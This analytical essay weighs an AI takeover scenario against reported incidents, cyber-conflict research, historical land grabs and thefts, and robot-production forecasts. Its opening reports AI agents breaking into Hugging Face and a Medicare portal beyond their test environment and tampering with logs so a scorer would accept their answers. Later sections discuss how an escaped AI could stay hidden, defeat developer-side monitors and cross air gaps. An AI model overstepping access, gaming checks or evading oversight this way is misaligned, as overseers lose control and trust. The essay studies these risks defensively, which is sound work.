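The other incident took much longer to come to light. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes these dates from documents tabled in parliament.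 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks after the email. He said investigators would also ask why the government's systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion begins | 8 July | 19 June |
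| Victim learns of it | By 16 July (within 8 days), through its own detection | 11 September (84 days), through OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents | 20 July (12 days) | By 12 August (54 days) |
| Public learns of the intrusion | 16 July (8 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
| Public learns whose agents did it | 21 July (13 days) | 24 September (97 days) |

(Some reports give 18 June for the Medicare breach, which was the date in the United States. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) therefore counts 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's email, where Australian dates give 83.)

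In July the victim noticed the intrusion, but the developer did not. Neither noticed the June breach, and the developer found it only through a search it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

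The 97 days also include delays after detection. As far as anyone has established, nobody knew for the first 54 days. OpenAI then held the information for 29 days because, Kwon said, it wanted to understand more of the facts first. The last 14 days passed inside the Australian government. The agency took almost 36 hours to read the email, which had gone to an inbox for tips from the public, and did not confirm the weakness until 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

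If the fast phase of a conflict lasts hours or days, all of these lags are far too long. Even the 12 days that OpenAI took to recognise its own agents would have outlasted that phase. But 97 days is short compared with a physical phase lasting two years. An AI discovered after three months would still need humans for another 21 months.

The comparison has a serious weakness because the lag can be measured only for intrusions that were discovered. OpenAI told the inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* describes two attempted intrusions in late May, at a university library and a public data site, that became public only in September. Nobody can say how many similar cases remain unknown, so the lags in the table are probably shorter than the true average.

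OpenAI has since become faster. Kwon said that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to a newer intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The cut from twelve weeks to two days suggests that much of the delay in June was neglect. But the new alarm is software on the developer's computers, so although it should catch a careless agent, it would be among the first things to fail in Shulman's scenario. OpenAI's search through old records, which covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, has the same weakness. OpenAI's own models do part of the reviewing, so the search depends on some of the company's AI systems reporting on others.

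The agents in the July attack had already produced a crude version of the reassuring report. According to the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which studied the attack, the agents spent much of their effort tampering with the logs of their own actions. They wanted only to make an automated scorer accept their test answers as legitimate. They left behind about 70,000 messages, which investigators could read afterwards. An AI that controlled the servers would presumably leave less evidence.

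The check that worked in July was one the attacker did not control. Hugging Face ran its own systems and had no reason to trust OpenAI's. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, safety filters blocked the material, so they used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that they could run themselves. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* suggests that OpenAI might not have identified the attack without Hugging Face. Shulman's scenario rules out this kind of help because it assumes that every capable AI has been subverted. The events of July count most directly against that assumption, though they involved much weaker systems that had no plan to take control of anything.

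### Why cyberattacks have not decided wars

States with skilled hackers have not yet settled a conflict by controlling computers, which suggests that such control is not enough. The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that cyberattacks have never disabled an adversary's society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has every reason to use all it has. He thinks cyber operations are the area where an AGI would most plausibly outperform people, but that fighting more effectively there would fall far short of leaving an enemy defenceless.

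Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict, explained this record in his 2021 article *The Subversive Trilemma*. A hacker has to work through the victim's machines without being noticed. Maschmeyer argued that this creates a trade-off between an operation's speed, its intensity (the scale of its effects) and the attacker's control over those effects, so improving one tends to worsen the other two. A quick operation leaves little time to learn how the target works, while a large one is harder to keep secret and easier to lose control of. He examined five major disruptive operations against Ukraine and concluded that the trade-off had limited the strategic value of all five. One of them, the self-spreading program NotPetya, caused billions of dollars in losses, but its makers lost control of it and it spread far beyond Ukraine.

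This trade-off would be less severe for a far more capable attacker. It could study a target with thousands of copies of itself at once and learn in days what takes a human team months. It would still have difficulty predicting what happens when an unfamiliar system breaks, especially if it couldn't find out without breaking the system.

Shulman's AI can take over a limited set of computers slowly and quietly, then wait for people to build it an army. In Maschmeyer's terms, it gives up speed to gain intensity and control. The record in Ukraine is therefore good evidence that an AI would fail if it tried to disable a country in an afternoon, but weaker evidence that it would fail if it stayed hidden for two years. The main danger to the slower AI is discovery.

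### Which limits would hold against a stronger attacker

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn collected arguments that AI will favor attackers and arguments that it will favor defenders. He asked how each would change at several levels of AI ability, up to systems that are better than any human expert but still face mathematical and physical limits. He concluded that cybersecurity has too many aspects for a single answer about which side AI helps. His individual arguments are more useful for judging Shulman's case than an overall verdict would be.

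A single action on a network can take a fraction of a second, but campaigns move much more slowly because officials have to weigh technical, legal and political concerns before approving them. Lohn expects campaigns to stay slow for as long as people want to control the agents that act for them. The need for approval would delay a state that uses AI against another state, unless fear of a rival leads it to delegate the decisions. An AI that has escaped human control would not need officials' approval, though it might still need the agreement of other AIs, which could disagree about when to act.

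Preparation also takes time. Attackers have to study a target, get in and extend their access, often in that order. Some analysts think Russia's cyber operations in 2022 achieved little because its hackers had too little warning of the invasion. Lohn notes that one slow part is enough to keep the whole campaign slow. Suppose AI can do 90 days of a 100-day campaign a hundred times faster, but the other 10 days are spent waiting for somebody at the target to do something, such as replace a machine. The campaign then takes 10.9 days, which is only about nine times faster.

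This limit would hold against an AI that attacks a foreign power station from outside, but it does much less to protect the AI's own developer. An AI that runs on the developer's servers and helps write the software that governs them already has access that an outside attacker would spend most of the campaign trying to get.

Defenders can also limit the damage in advance, however skilled the attacker is, by keeping backups, paper ballots and manual controls and by leaving the most dangerous systems off the internet. Weisiger relies on this last measure when he says that an AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. In the Hugging Face case, agents did reach the internet from an OpenAI test environment that had no direct internet access, but the environment was not air-gapped, because it was still connected to other machines.

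A true air gap should hold against much better hackers, as long as everything behind it is trustworthy. In Shulman's scenario, the robots and their programming come from AI systems that made them vulnerable from the start. People would bring those vulnerabilities across the gap by installing the new equipment. An old missile base with old electronics would be safer than a new automated one.

Manual controls have a similar weakness. Lohn warns that people lose skills when AI does their work, and that designers may stop including manual controls, as in a self-driving car with no steering wheel. These safeguards would be strongest at the start of the physical phase and would weaken as automated factories replaced staffed ones. If people wait for certainty before using them, the new factories may no longer have manual controls.

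Better hacking cannot overcome some limits. No attacker can guess a long random password faster than the available computing power allows, or send data faster than a connection can carry it. Copying ten terabytes over a line that carries 100 megabits a second takes about nine days. If the attacker can use only 1 percent of the line without standing out, it takes about two and a half years. Lohn mentions mathematical results that limit how aggressive an attacker can be while remaining undetected. These bounds protect people only if somebody measures the traffic on equipment that the AI doesn't control.

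Software can also be mathematically proven secure. Lohn writes that even a superintelligent AI could not break such software directly, though it could attack the assumptions behind the proof, such as the hardware working as specified. If developers proved the controls on their AI systems secure in this way and checked the proofs independently, Shulman's first step would become much harder. Most software today has no such proof, and most encryption is only believed to be hard to break.

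The firmest limit on an AI that has taken control of computers is that they are physical. The most capable AI systems run in large data centres that need a great deal of power and cooling, and a person can open a circuit breaker by hand without using any software the AI controls. Until the AI has machines to guard the breaker or a power supply that people cannot cut, people who have lost control of the computers can still change the outcome, provided that somebody outside the AI's control tells them they have lost it.

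## Money and territory that are taken quickly and sometimes taken back

A fast attacker can take money and territory as well as computers. Hackers can empty an account in minutes and soldiers can occupy an island overnight, but the owner sometimes gets everything back. Whether the attacker keeps a quick gain depends mostly on whether the losing side can still respond and does so.

### Holding a claim and having it enforced

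Most wealth consists of claims. A bank balance is a bank's promise to pay, and a share entitles its holder to a vote and a part of the profits. A cryptocurrency balance is an entry in a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers keep in agreement. Anyone who can alter the record of a claim can take it over at once. Enforcing the claim then requires other people to act, as when a bank pays out, a court evicts a tenant, or a merchant hands over goods. A thief depends on these people until he has exchanged the claim for something they cannot take back.

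In spring 2016, users of the Ethereum blockchain put money into The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation"), an investment fund without managers. The fund's rules were a program that nobody could change or stop after its launch on 30 April. Investors who wanted to leave had to split off into a "child DAO", a copy of the fund that held their share.

The program paid departing investors before it reduced their balances. On 17 June an attacker exploited this flaw by requesting another withdrawal after each payment, dozens of times in a row. According to course notes by Digital AI Finance, the attacker took 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency. That was about 30 percent of the fund and worth about $60 million at the time.

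The stolen ether went into a child DAO, where the rules locked it for 28 days. In Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026), a former Cornell computer scientist recalls fearing, before the theft, that the fund's waiting periods and voting rounds would distort investors' incentives. These rules turned out to be the investors' best protection because they also applied to the thief.

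During the wait, friendly hackers used the same flaw to move the remaining 8 million or so ether out of the attacker's reach, according to the P2P Foundation's *DAO Hack*. Ethereum's users then argued about whether to rewrite the record. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, they rewrote it, moving about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the rescuers' accounts into a contract that repaid investors. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) records that the change left Ethereum's other rules as they were. Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that roughly 85 percent of the miners, who ran the computers that extended the blockchain, had adopted the new version and that investors had received about 4.5 million ether.

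The 28-day lock ran out on 15 July, five days before the rewrite. The money stayed safe after that because the exit procedure also required the thief to propose a payment and wait for the vote. If the lock had been the only delay, Ethereum's users would have needed to agree on the rewrite five days sooner.

Nobody had the authority to order the miners to go along, and some refused. They continued the old record under the name Ethereum Classic, and the thief's claim was still valid on it. In September 2016 Ethereum Classic was worth $119 million in total, and the thief held about 5 percent of it, or around $7 million, according to Fortune (2016). The claim had lost nearly nine-tenths of its dollar value since the theft because most people had moved to the new record.

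### When the money gets away

Earlier that year, hackers had robbed Bangladesh's central bank, which kept part of its reserves at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In the early hours of 5 February, they sent the New York Fed 35 payment orders in Bangladesh Bank's name, totaling nearly $1 billion. They sent the orders over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to instruct one another. Fortune (2016) reported that thirty never went through. Four others sent $81 million to a bank in the Philippines, and one sent $20 million to a Sri Lankan company whose name the hackers had misspelled.

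The misspelling led Pan Asia Banking Corporation, a Sri Lankan bank, to stop the $20 million payment. Bangladesh Bank gave awards to Pan Asia officials in 2025, according to Ada Derana's *Bangladesh Bank honours Sri Lankan bankers for foiling 2016 cyber heist* (2025).

The $81 million was harder to stop. The theft fell on a Friday, a day off in Bangladesh, and the following Monday was a holiday in the Philippines. Most of the money then went through Philippine casinos, which were covered by a secrecy law and had little oversight, according to Bangladesh Post's *$81mn seized from Philippine bank over Bangladesh Bank heist*. The Philippine bank, Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation, returned $68,000. Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist* reports that other efforts recovered about $14 million, while Bangladesh Post puts the total recovered from the Philippines at about $18 million. By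 either figure, more than $60 million is still missing.

Bangladesh has had some success in court. In February 2024 a New York appeals court kept Bangladesh's suit against RCBC in New York, according to The Business Standard's *NY Supreme Court rules in favour of BB in $81m theft case*. In September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the seizure of the full $81 million from RCBC, and the head of the investigation hoped the money would follow "very soon", according to bdnews24's *Court orders seizure of $81mn from Philippines' RCBC* (2025). But the Dhaka court cannot itself collect from a bank in Manila, so Bangladesh now has its own claim without enforcement. The criminal case at home has moved no faster. By November 2026 investigators had postponed their report for the hundredth time, according to a Bengali-language article by bdnews24 (2026).

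On 21 February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time, and the FBI blamed North Korea within a week. Bybit's staff had approved the transfer because tampered software showed them a routine payment, and no waiting period delayed it. Within about two weeks the thieves had exchanged most of the ether for bitcoin and spread it over thousands of addresses. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said in April that investigators could still trace about two-thirds of the money but had frozen less than 4 percent.

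After the Bybit theft, some people asked Ethereum to repeat its 2016 rescue of The DAO's ether. Tim Beiko, who coordinates Ethereum's developers, explained why this was impractical. The DAO's ether had sat in one place for a month, so users could move it without disturbing anybody else's, whereas Bybit's was already passing to other people. Some of the businesses and network operators along the way also did not want to stop it. On THORChain, a network through which the thieves exchanged much of the ether, some operators voted to halt trading in it, but others quickly voted to resume.

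### Freezing $300 billion

Governments can block access to financial assets as quickly as thieves can steal them. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies barred their institutions from dealing with Russia's central bank. Russia lost the use of about $300 billion, nearly half of its reserves, though it still legally owned the money. Much of it was held at Euroclear, a Belgian company that keeps securities for other institutions and obeyed Belgian and EU law.

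The freeze covered only reserves held in countries that joined it. China did not join, so Russia kept its yuan, about a sixth of the total. It also kept its gold, about a fifth, which it stored at home. The allies found it much harder to agree on taking the frozen money than on blocking it. In 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion and to cover the repayments from the income that the assets earn. In December 2025 the EU made its freeze open-ended, but its leaders could not agree to lend Ukraine the assets themselves, partly because Belgium feared that Russia would sue.

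Delay explains much of the contrast between The DAO and Bybit. The stolen ether was visible on a public record in both cases, but only The DAO's owners had weeks to act. Delay helps little, though, unless the people who can stop the money are willing to, as they were in Sri Lanka. In the Philippines, by contrast, courts later convicted RCBC officials for their part in the theft, according to the Bangladeshi news agency BSS. Where control is spread among many people, enough of them have to agree, as most of Ethereum's miners did and THORChain's operators did not.

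A theft that nobody can reverse may still be too small to win a conflict. Shulman told Patel that an AI would not build a nation-scale military by stealing tens of billions of dollars. The United States spends close to $1 trillion a year on its armed forces, so the Bybit haul would cover about 13 hours of that spending. Shulman thought stolen money would be more useful for hiring people, including criminals, to carry out physical tasks under false pretences. Patel objected that somebody has to open the bank accounts and move the money in person. The Bangladesh theft supports his point, since the thieves needed accounts and casinos in Manila. The Bybit thieves needed much less help, at least until they wanted to exchange what they had stolen for ordinary money.

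### Land grabs since 1918

Taking control of land requires occupying it, not just changing a record, and the former owner can usually see who has done so. States still often seize land and keep it without a war. Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, has studied how they do it.

Altman illustrates the options with an armed robber who wants a rich man's wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take it (brute force), threaten to shoot unless he hands it over (coercion), or grab it and bet that the man will not attack to recover it. The last option is a **fait accompli**, a quick seizure that leaves the other side to accept the loss or escalate to reverse it. In his slides *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), Altman adds that it works only when the aims are limited, because the victim can still fight back and the loss must be one the victim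 will tolerate.

To find out how common each method is, Altman collected the territorial gains that states made between 1918 and 2016. He classed attempts to conquer a whole state as brute force, seizures of small parts of a state as faits accomplis, and land given up under a public threat as coercion. *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (The National Interest, 2018) reports that he counted 112 faits accomplis and only 13 coerced handovers. From 1945 onward there were 82 faits accomplis and 2 coerced handovers.

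Of the 112 land grabs, 28 were immediate attempts by a victim to retake what it had just lost, which leaves 84 separate seizures. Victims therefore tried to reverse one in three of these right away. That is only a rough guide to how often the gains lasted, because some of those attempts failed and other victims waited before acting. War was much rarer. In his slides, Altman counts 28 separate seizures of islands since 1918, and only the Argentine seizure of the Falklands led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them.

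These figures make quick seizures look safer than they would be against a more valuable target. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman found that states had increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison to lower the risk of war. Victims may have let many of these places go because they cared little about them. A government would presumably care more about its main data centres than about an empty island. According to New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"*, Altman's 2026 book draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and traces many of the wars since 1945 to faits accomplis that the attacker had misjudged.

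### Two conquests that failed and one that held

| | Falklands | Kuwait | Crimea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Argentina | Iraq | Russia |
| Seizure begins | 2 April 1982 | 2 August 1990 | 27 February 2014 |
| Counterattack begins | Fleet sails on 5 April | Bombing begins on 17 January 1991 | None in 2014 |
| Fighting for the territory ends | 14 June 1982 | 28 February 1991 | Russia annexes it on 18 March 2014 |
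| Time until reversal | 73 days | 210 days | Not reversed |

Argentina took the Falklands in a day from a small force of British marines. The invasion did no damage to the ships that would take the islands back, which were some 8,000 miles away. Argentina's rulers relied entirely on Britain not wanting to fight. Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, calls this a classic case of leaders believing the other side would not fight, and remarks that the British navy arguably had not expected to be sent either. Waiting might have helped Argentina more than speed, because Britain had just agreed to sell Australia the *Invincible*, one of the two aircraft carriers it sent south.

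Iraq's attack on Kuwait was brute force by Altman's definition, and it worked against Kuwait. Iraq overran the country in about two days, and what remained of Kuwait's army could not have retaken it alone. But Iraq had not disabled the forces of other countries that could reverse the conquest. Over more than five months, the United States and its allies moved hundreds of thousands of troops through Saudi ports and airfields while Iraq's army stayed in Kuwait. The ground offensive that then drove Iraq out took about 100 hours.

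In Crimea, Russian soldiers without insignia seized the regional parliament five days after Ukraine's president fled the capital. They surrounded Ukrainian bases on the peninsula but left most of Ukraine's army intact. That army was in poor condition, and on 28 February the acting defence minister told colleagues he could put together only about 5,000 combat-ready troops. Ukraine's new leaders feared that resistance would bring a full invasion, and no ally offered to fight. Crimea is larger than most land grabs, as Kofman points out, but Russia made the usual bet that its opponent would not fight back, and it was right.

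In all three cases, the outcome depended on whether the fast move disabled the slower means of reversing it or the will to use them. Argentina's move did neither. Iraq disabled Kuwait's means but not its allies' means or will. When Russia took Crimea in 2014, Ukraine and its partners had weak means of reversing the seizure and even less will to use them. Even so, Crimea was not decided in the strict sense that March, because they still had moves that they chose not to make. Crimea then became harder to retake. By the time the full-scale war began in 2022, Russia had had eight years to fortify the peninsula and had built a bridge joining it to the Russian mainland.

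Defenders can also strengthen their will in advance, often cheaply. Altman recommends tripwires, small forces whose presence makes a bloodless seizure impossible, as the Western garrisons in West Berlin did. Kofman cites the small force Sweden put on the island of Gotland. Such a force does not need to be able to win, because an attacker will know that taking the place means a fight, which removes the main attraction of a fait accompli.

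### Factories, chips and robots

An AI system, or a company using one, could buy a controlling stake in a robot manufacturer in an afternoon, through a chain of shell companies if necessary. But courts, regulators and managers would still have to honour the buyer's claim, and officials and workers might refuse. Some governments already impose waiting periods like the one that saved The DAO's investors. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must generally notify the authorities and wait 30 days before completing it, which gives officials time to object.

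The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, showed that owning a company does not guarantee control of it. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to take powers over Nexperia's decisions, and a week later an Amsterdam court suspended its chief executive and put nearly all its shares under outside management. These actions left the owner with little control. But Nexperia packaged most of its chips at a plant in China, and the Chinese government stopped that plant from exporting. European carmakers began to run short of parts, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order. Each government could control the part of the company in its own territory. An AI that bought factories around the world would have the same problem as Nexperia's owner in any country where the local authorities did not support it.

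Computing power is harder to take back, because the thief can use it up. Suppose an AI obtains 100,000 advanced chips by fraud, and the authorities recover them after 33 days, the time Ethereum's users took to recover their stolen funds. By then the AI has had about 79 million hours of chip time. It can copy whatever it has trained to other machines, where seizing the chips won't remove it, just as the thieves in Manila turned a bank balance into something the bank could no longer cancel. If the AI had spent the same 33 days starting to build a factory, the authorities would recover a building site with most of its value intact. Slow construction therefore helps people reverse a quick gain, if they notice the gain.

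With robots, there may be no difference between claiming something and enforcing the claim. Stolen money is useless if everyone refuses to accept it, but a robot follows its software, whoever legally owns it. An AI that controls enough armed robots can guard what it has taken and ignore the courts. Its position is then more like Iraq's after the seizure of Kuwait. The AI may have beaten everyone within reach, but humans can still win if a stronger force exists outside its control and has somewhere safe to gather. To prevent that, the AI would need to attack the equivalent of the Saudi ports, which Iraq left in working order.

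Altman's condition about limited aims also applies. Humans would have little reason to accept losing every factory and power station at once, so an AI or a state that tried to take them all would need to win by brute force. It would do better to take small pieces, none of them worth a war. China did something like this in the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where it built up land on disputed reefs. Altman asks whether that is coercion or a fait accompli, and whether another fait accompli could stop it. Robot factories, private power plants and automated guards could accumulate in the same way, each with a plausible commercial purpose. To resist, governments would have to decide beforehand which addition they would fight over, and somebody would have to watch for it.

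In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which Kofman counts as a fait accompli over strategic position, surveillance gave the United States time to respond. American aircraft photographed the Soviet missile sites while workers were still building them, before all the missiles were ready. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and two weeks after the photographs the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw missiles from Turkey.

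How long a slower force can take to respond depends on how fast the other side is building. The coalition took 210 days to free Kuwait, and Iraq could not multiply its army in that time. If an AI's robots doubled every six months, it would have 2.2 times as many after 210 days, and a coalition with a large initial advantage could still defeat it. If they doubled every month, it would have about 120 times as many, and a force that could have beaten it on the first day would no longer be strong enough.

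## How long the physical part takes

An AI's factories might double every month or only every two years, and a coalition that needs seven months to gather would face a very different opponent in each case. Nobody has seen robots build robot factories, so every estimate of their speed is based on something else, such as ordinary factories, wartime production or insects. These estimates cover the physical work as a whole. The interval between the outcome being decided and the work being finished can be shorter, because people may still be able to win when the work begins and lose that chance only halfway through.

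### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they describe as rough, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the process into three stages: human labour directed by AI, fully autonomous robot factories, and manufacturing at the atomic scale. They expect it to start later than the rapid improvement of AI software and to run more slowly. A trained AI can run as millions of copies, but a perfected robot design would take years to reach a million units.

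In the stage of directed human labour, an AI watches workers through cameras and microphones, tells each of them what to do next and coordinates the whole site. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Bringing ordinary workers close to the level of the best would roughly double output, running every firm as well as the best firms would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round down. This gain happens only once, so it has no doubling time. The estimate also looks optimistic for heavy industry, where a better crew can't get ten times the steel from a furnace that already runs day and night.

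Once robots can do all the physical work, including making more robots, growth can compound. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the doubling time is about a year at the start of this stage. One of their two methods compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to a little less than half the value of their buildings and equipment, so at that rate they would need about two years to reproduce them. Better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four, though fast construction costs more.

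The other method asks how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as the average person, would do the work of six, worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes existing factories. Building new ones within months would be far more expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Saving the salaries of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less, with good reason. It values a robot's work at a human wage, which would fall if millions of robots competed for it. At one point they describe the initial doubling time more loosely, as "a few years, rather than months or decades".

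Growth should then speed up, because manufacturers get more efficient as they produce more. Using cost records from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost of a robot to halve after the number of robots has doubled one to five times, which would halve the doubling time. If that takes three doublings and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. The number of robots would then grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years, instead of the nine it would take at one doubling a year.

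The estimated limit on how fast machines could multiply comes from biology. Small things reproduce faster than large ones, and fruit flies, which have brains and act on what they sense, can double their numbers in days. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think that atomic-scale machines might eventually double in days or weeks. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doublings.

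As a check, Davidson and Hadshar extended the cost trend from 100,000 robots to 100 trillion, the number that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power. The final doubling time was a few days with slow learning, a few hours with average learning and less than a second with fast learning. No factory will copy itself in under a second, so the cost trend cannot hold over that whole range. The fruit fly is better evidence, but it shows only that fast replicators can exist in nature, and nobody knows how long it would take to design one that could make steel or chips.

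### What robot makers produce now

Current production is tiny by comparison. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the output of five kinds of robot and how fast it has grown since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
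| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière doubt the six-month figure for humanoids. Production is easier to raise from hundreds to thousands than from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers want today's humanoids for research or marketing because the machines can do little useful work. Factory capacity is also a poor guide to production. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that the American company Agility Robotics has a factory that can build more than 10,000 humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière put its actual output at 150 to 500.

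Wartime production offers a way to estimate how a sudden surge in demand could speed up robot production. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. Across the closest comparisons, yearly growth multipliers rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar shock would shorten the doubling time to 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

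A shortage of gears could keep humanoid production from growing that fast. Each joint needs a precision reducer, a gear unit that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid needs six reducers of one kind, of which the world makes about 3 million a year, and four of another kind, of which it makes about 2 million. Each supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 output, and building that many would leave no reducers for anything else. At the recent growth rate, humanoid makers would reach this limit in about two and a half years. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, however, and Denain and Rivière think strong demand could increase reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

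A determined builder needs 6 to 9 months to open a new factory in China and usually more than two years in the West, though American carmakers have converted existing plants in 6 to 10 months. If demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. They assume that people run the expansion and that robots don't help build robots, so these figures are probably too low for a world with much more capable AI.

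### From twenty thousand robots to twenty million

One forecaster guesses that tens of millions of people now keep AI systems running. Suppose an AI needs 20 million capable humanoids, roughly one for each of them. Going by the growth rates in the table, the world had built about 20,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, not counting older social robots. Reaching 20 million takes ten doublings, or five years if the stock doubles every 6 months and ten years if it doubles every 12.

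| Robots at the start | Doublings needed | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1 million | 4.3 | 2.2 years | 4.3 years |
| 10 million | 1 | 6 months | 1 year |

The last doubling is the hardest because, at the faster pace, factories would have to build 10 million robots in six months, 40 times the rate that today's reducer output allows. The calculation also leaves out wear. If factories build as many robots in a year as existed at the start of the year, but a third of the old ones fail, the stock grows by only two-thirds and takes about 16 months to double. If robots last only a year, new ones just replace old ones and the stock does not grow.

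### Rebuilding a whole economy

Robots also need metal, machinery and electricity. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. From these he calculated how fast an economy without human workers could grow if it reinvested everything it made. With American production methods from 2017, it would double in size about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years.

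Today's economy could not grow at that speed immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* follows the transition for 71 industries. Machinery and metals double within months. Electricity and other utilities take 2.4 years if all equipment runs around the clock, and more than four years if it runs as it does now. With plausible construction delays and saving rates, the economy's first doubling takes four to five years, even with equipment running continuously. The second takes about two more years, because industry has the right machines by then.

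Binder's model has more than 20 million robots after about four years, somewhat sooner than in the faster case above, because existing industry builds most of the early ones. The main constraint in his model is energy rather than robots. But the model divides the economy into 71 broad industries, so it cannot show a shortage of one kind of gear, or of chips. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader argued that advanced chip production might be the real bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital needed and that extra spending could make up for long waits, but he accepted that the limit might be hidden inside a larger sector. A chip shortage would matter more to an AI than to the economy as a whole, because the AI needs chips to run.

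### Doing without people

An AI can win control of a country before it can run one alone. **Independence** is the share of its output that an AI system could still produce without human cooperation. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that a completely independent, or self-sufficient, population of AIs could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every person dropped dead.

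A self-sufficient population of AIs would need robots to run the power stations that supply its data centres, and to repair the stations, the buildings and the robots themselves. To replace worn-out chips, it would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits into them with some of the most complicated machines ever built. Bringing parts and materials to these sites would require driverless vehicles, roads, and ports that run without dockers. Cotra thinks AIs might manage all this within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

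The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it will take about fifty years for AI to stop needing humans. He puts the chance that this happens within twenty years at less than 10 percent, and the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 percent. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee agree that robots will become much better and disagree mostly about the last few percent of the work. Lee expects cheap specialised machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, while people carry parts or fix breakdowns. Because those jobs are scattered, the remaining people could not all live in one place. For example, an AI that needs a mineral from Chile would need people at the mine there.

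Repair is Lee's strongest point. A human body works for decades and heals its own cuts, whereas a robot whose elbow motor fails every week would spend much of its time under repair. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* allows a third of a robot's price per year for maintenance. A reader of the LessWrong version replied that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and go through two engines and three transmissions. The reader scaled up ordinary car maintenance to match and suggested that it would cost more than twice the purchase price. Robots that can repair other robots would lower the cost but still need spare parts.

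Lee asks how long it would take to restart chip factories if every employee disappeared and only the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks it might take decades, because thousands of workers have unwritten knowledge of particular machines. Cotra answers that chipmakers have a large incentive to train AI on this knowledge, since demand for chips already exceeds supply. She also expects AI to become good at learning unfamiliar jobs by doing them badly at first. Her answer is persuasive for chip factories, where automation is profitable, but less so for the small suppliers and distant mines they depend on.

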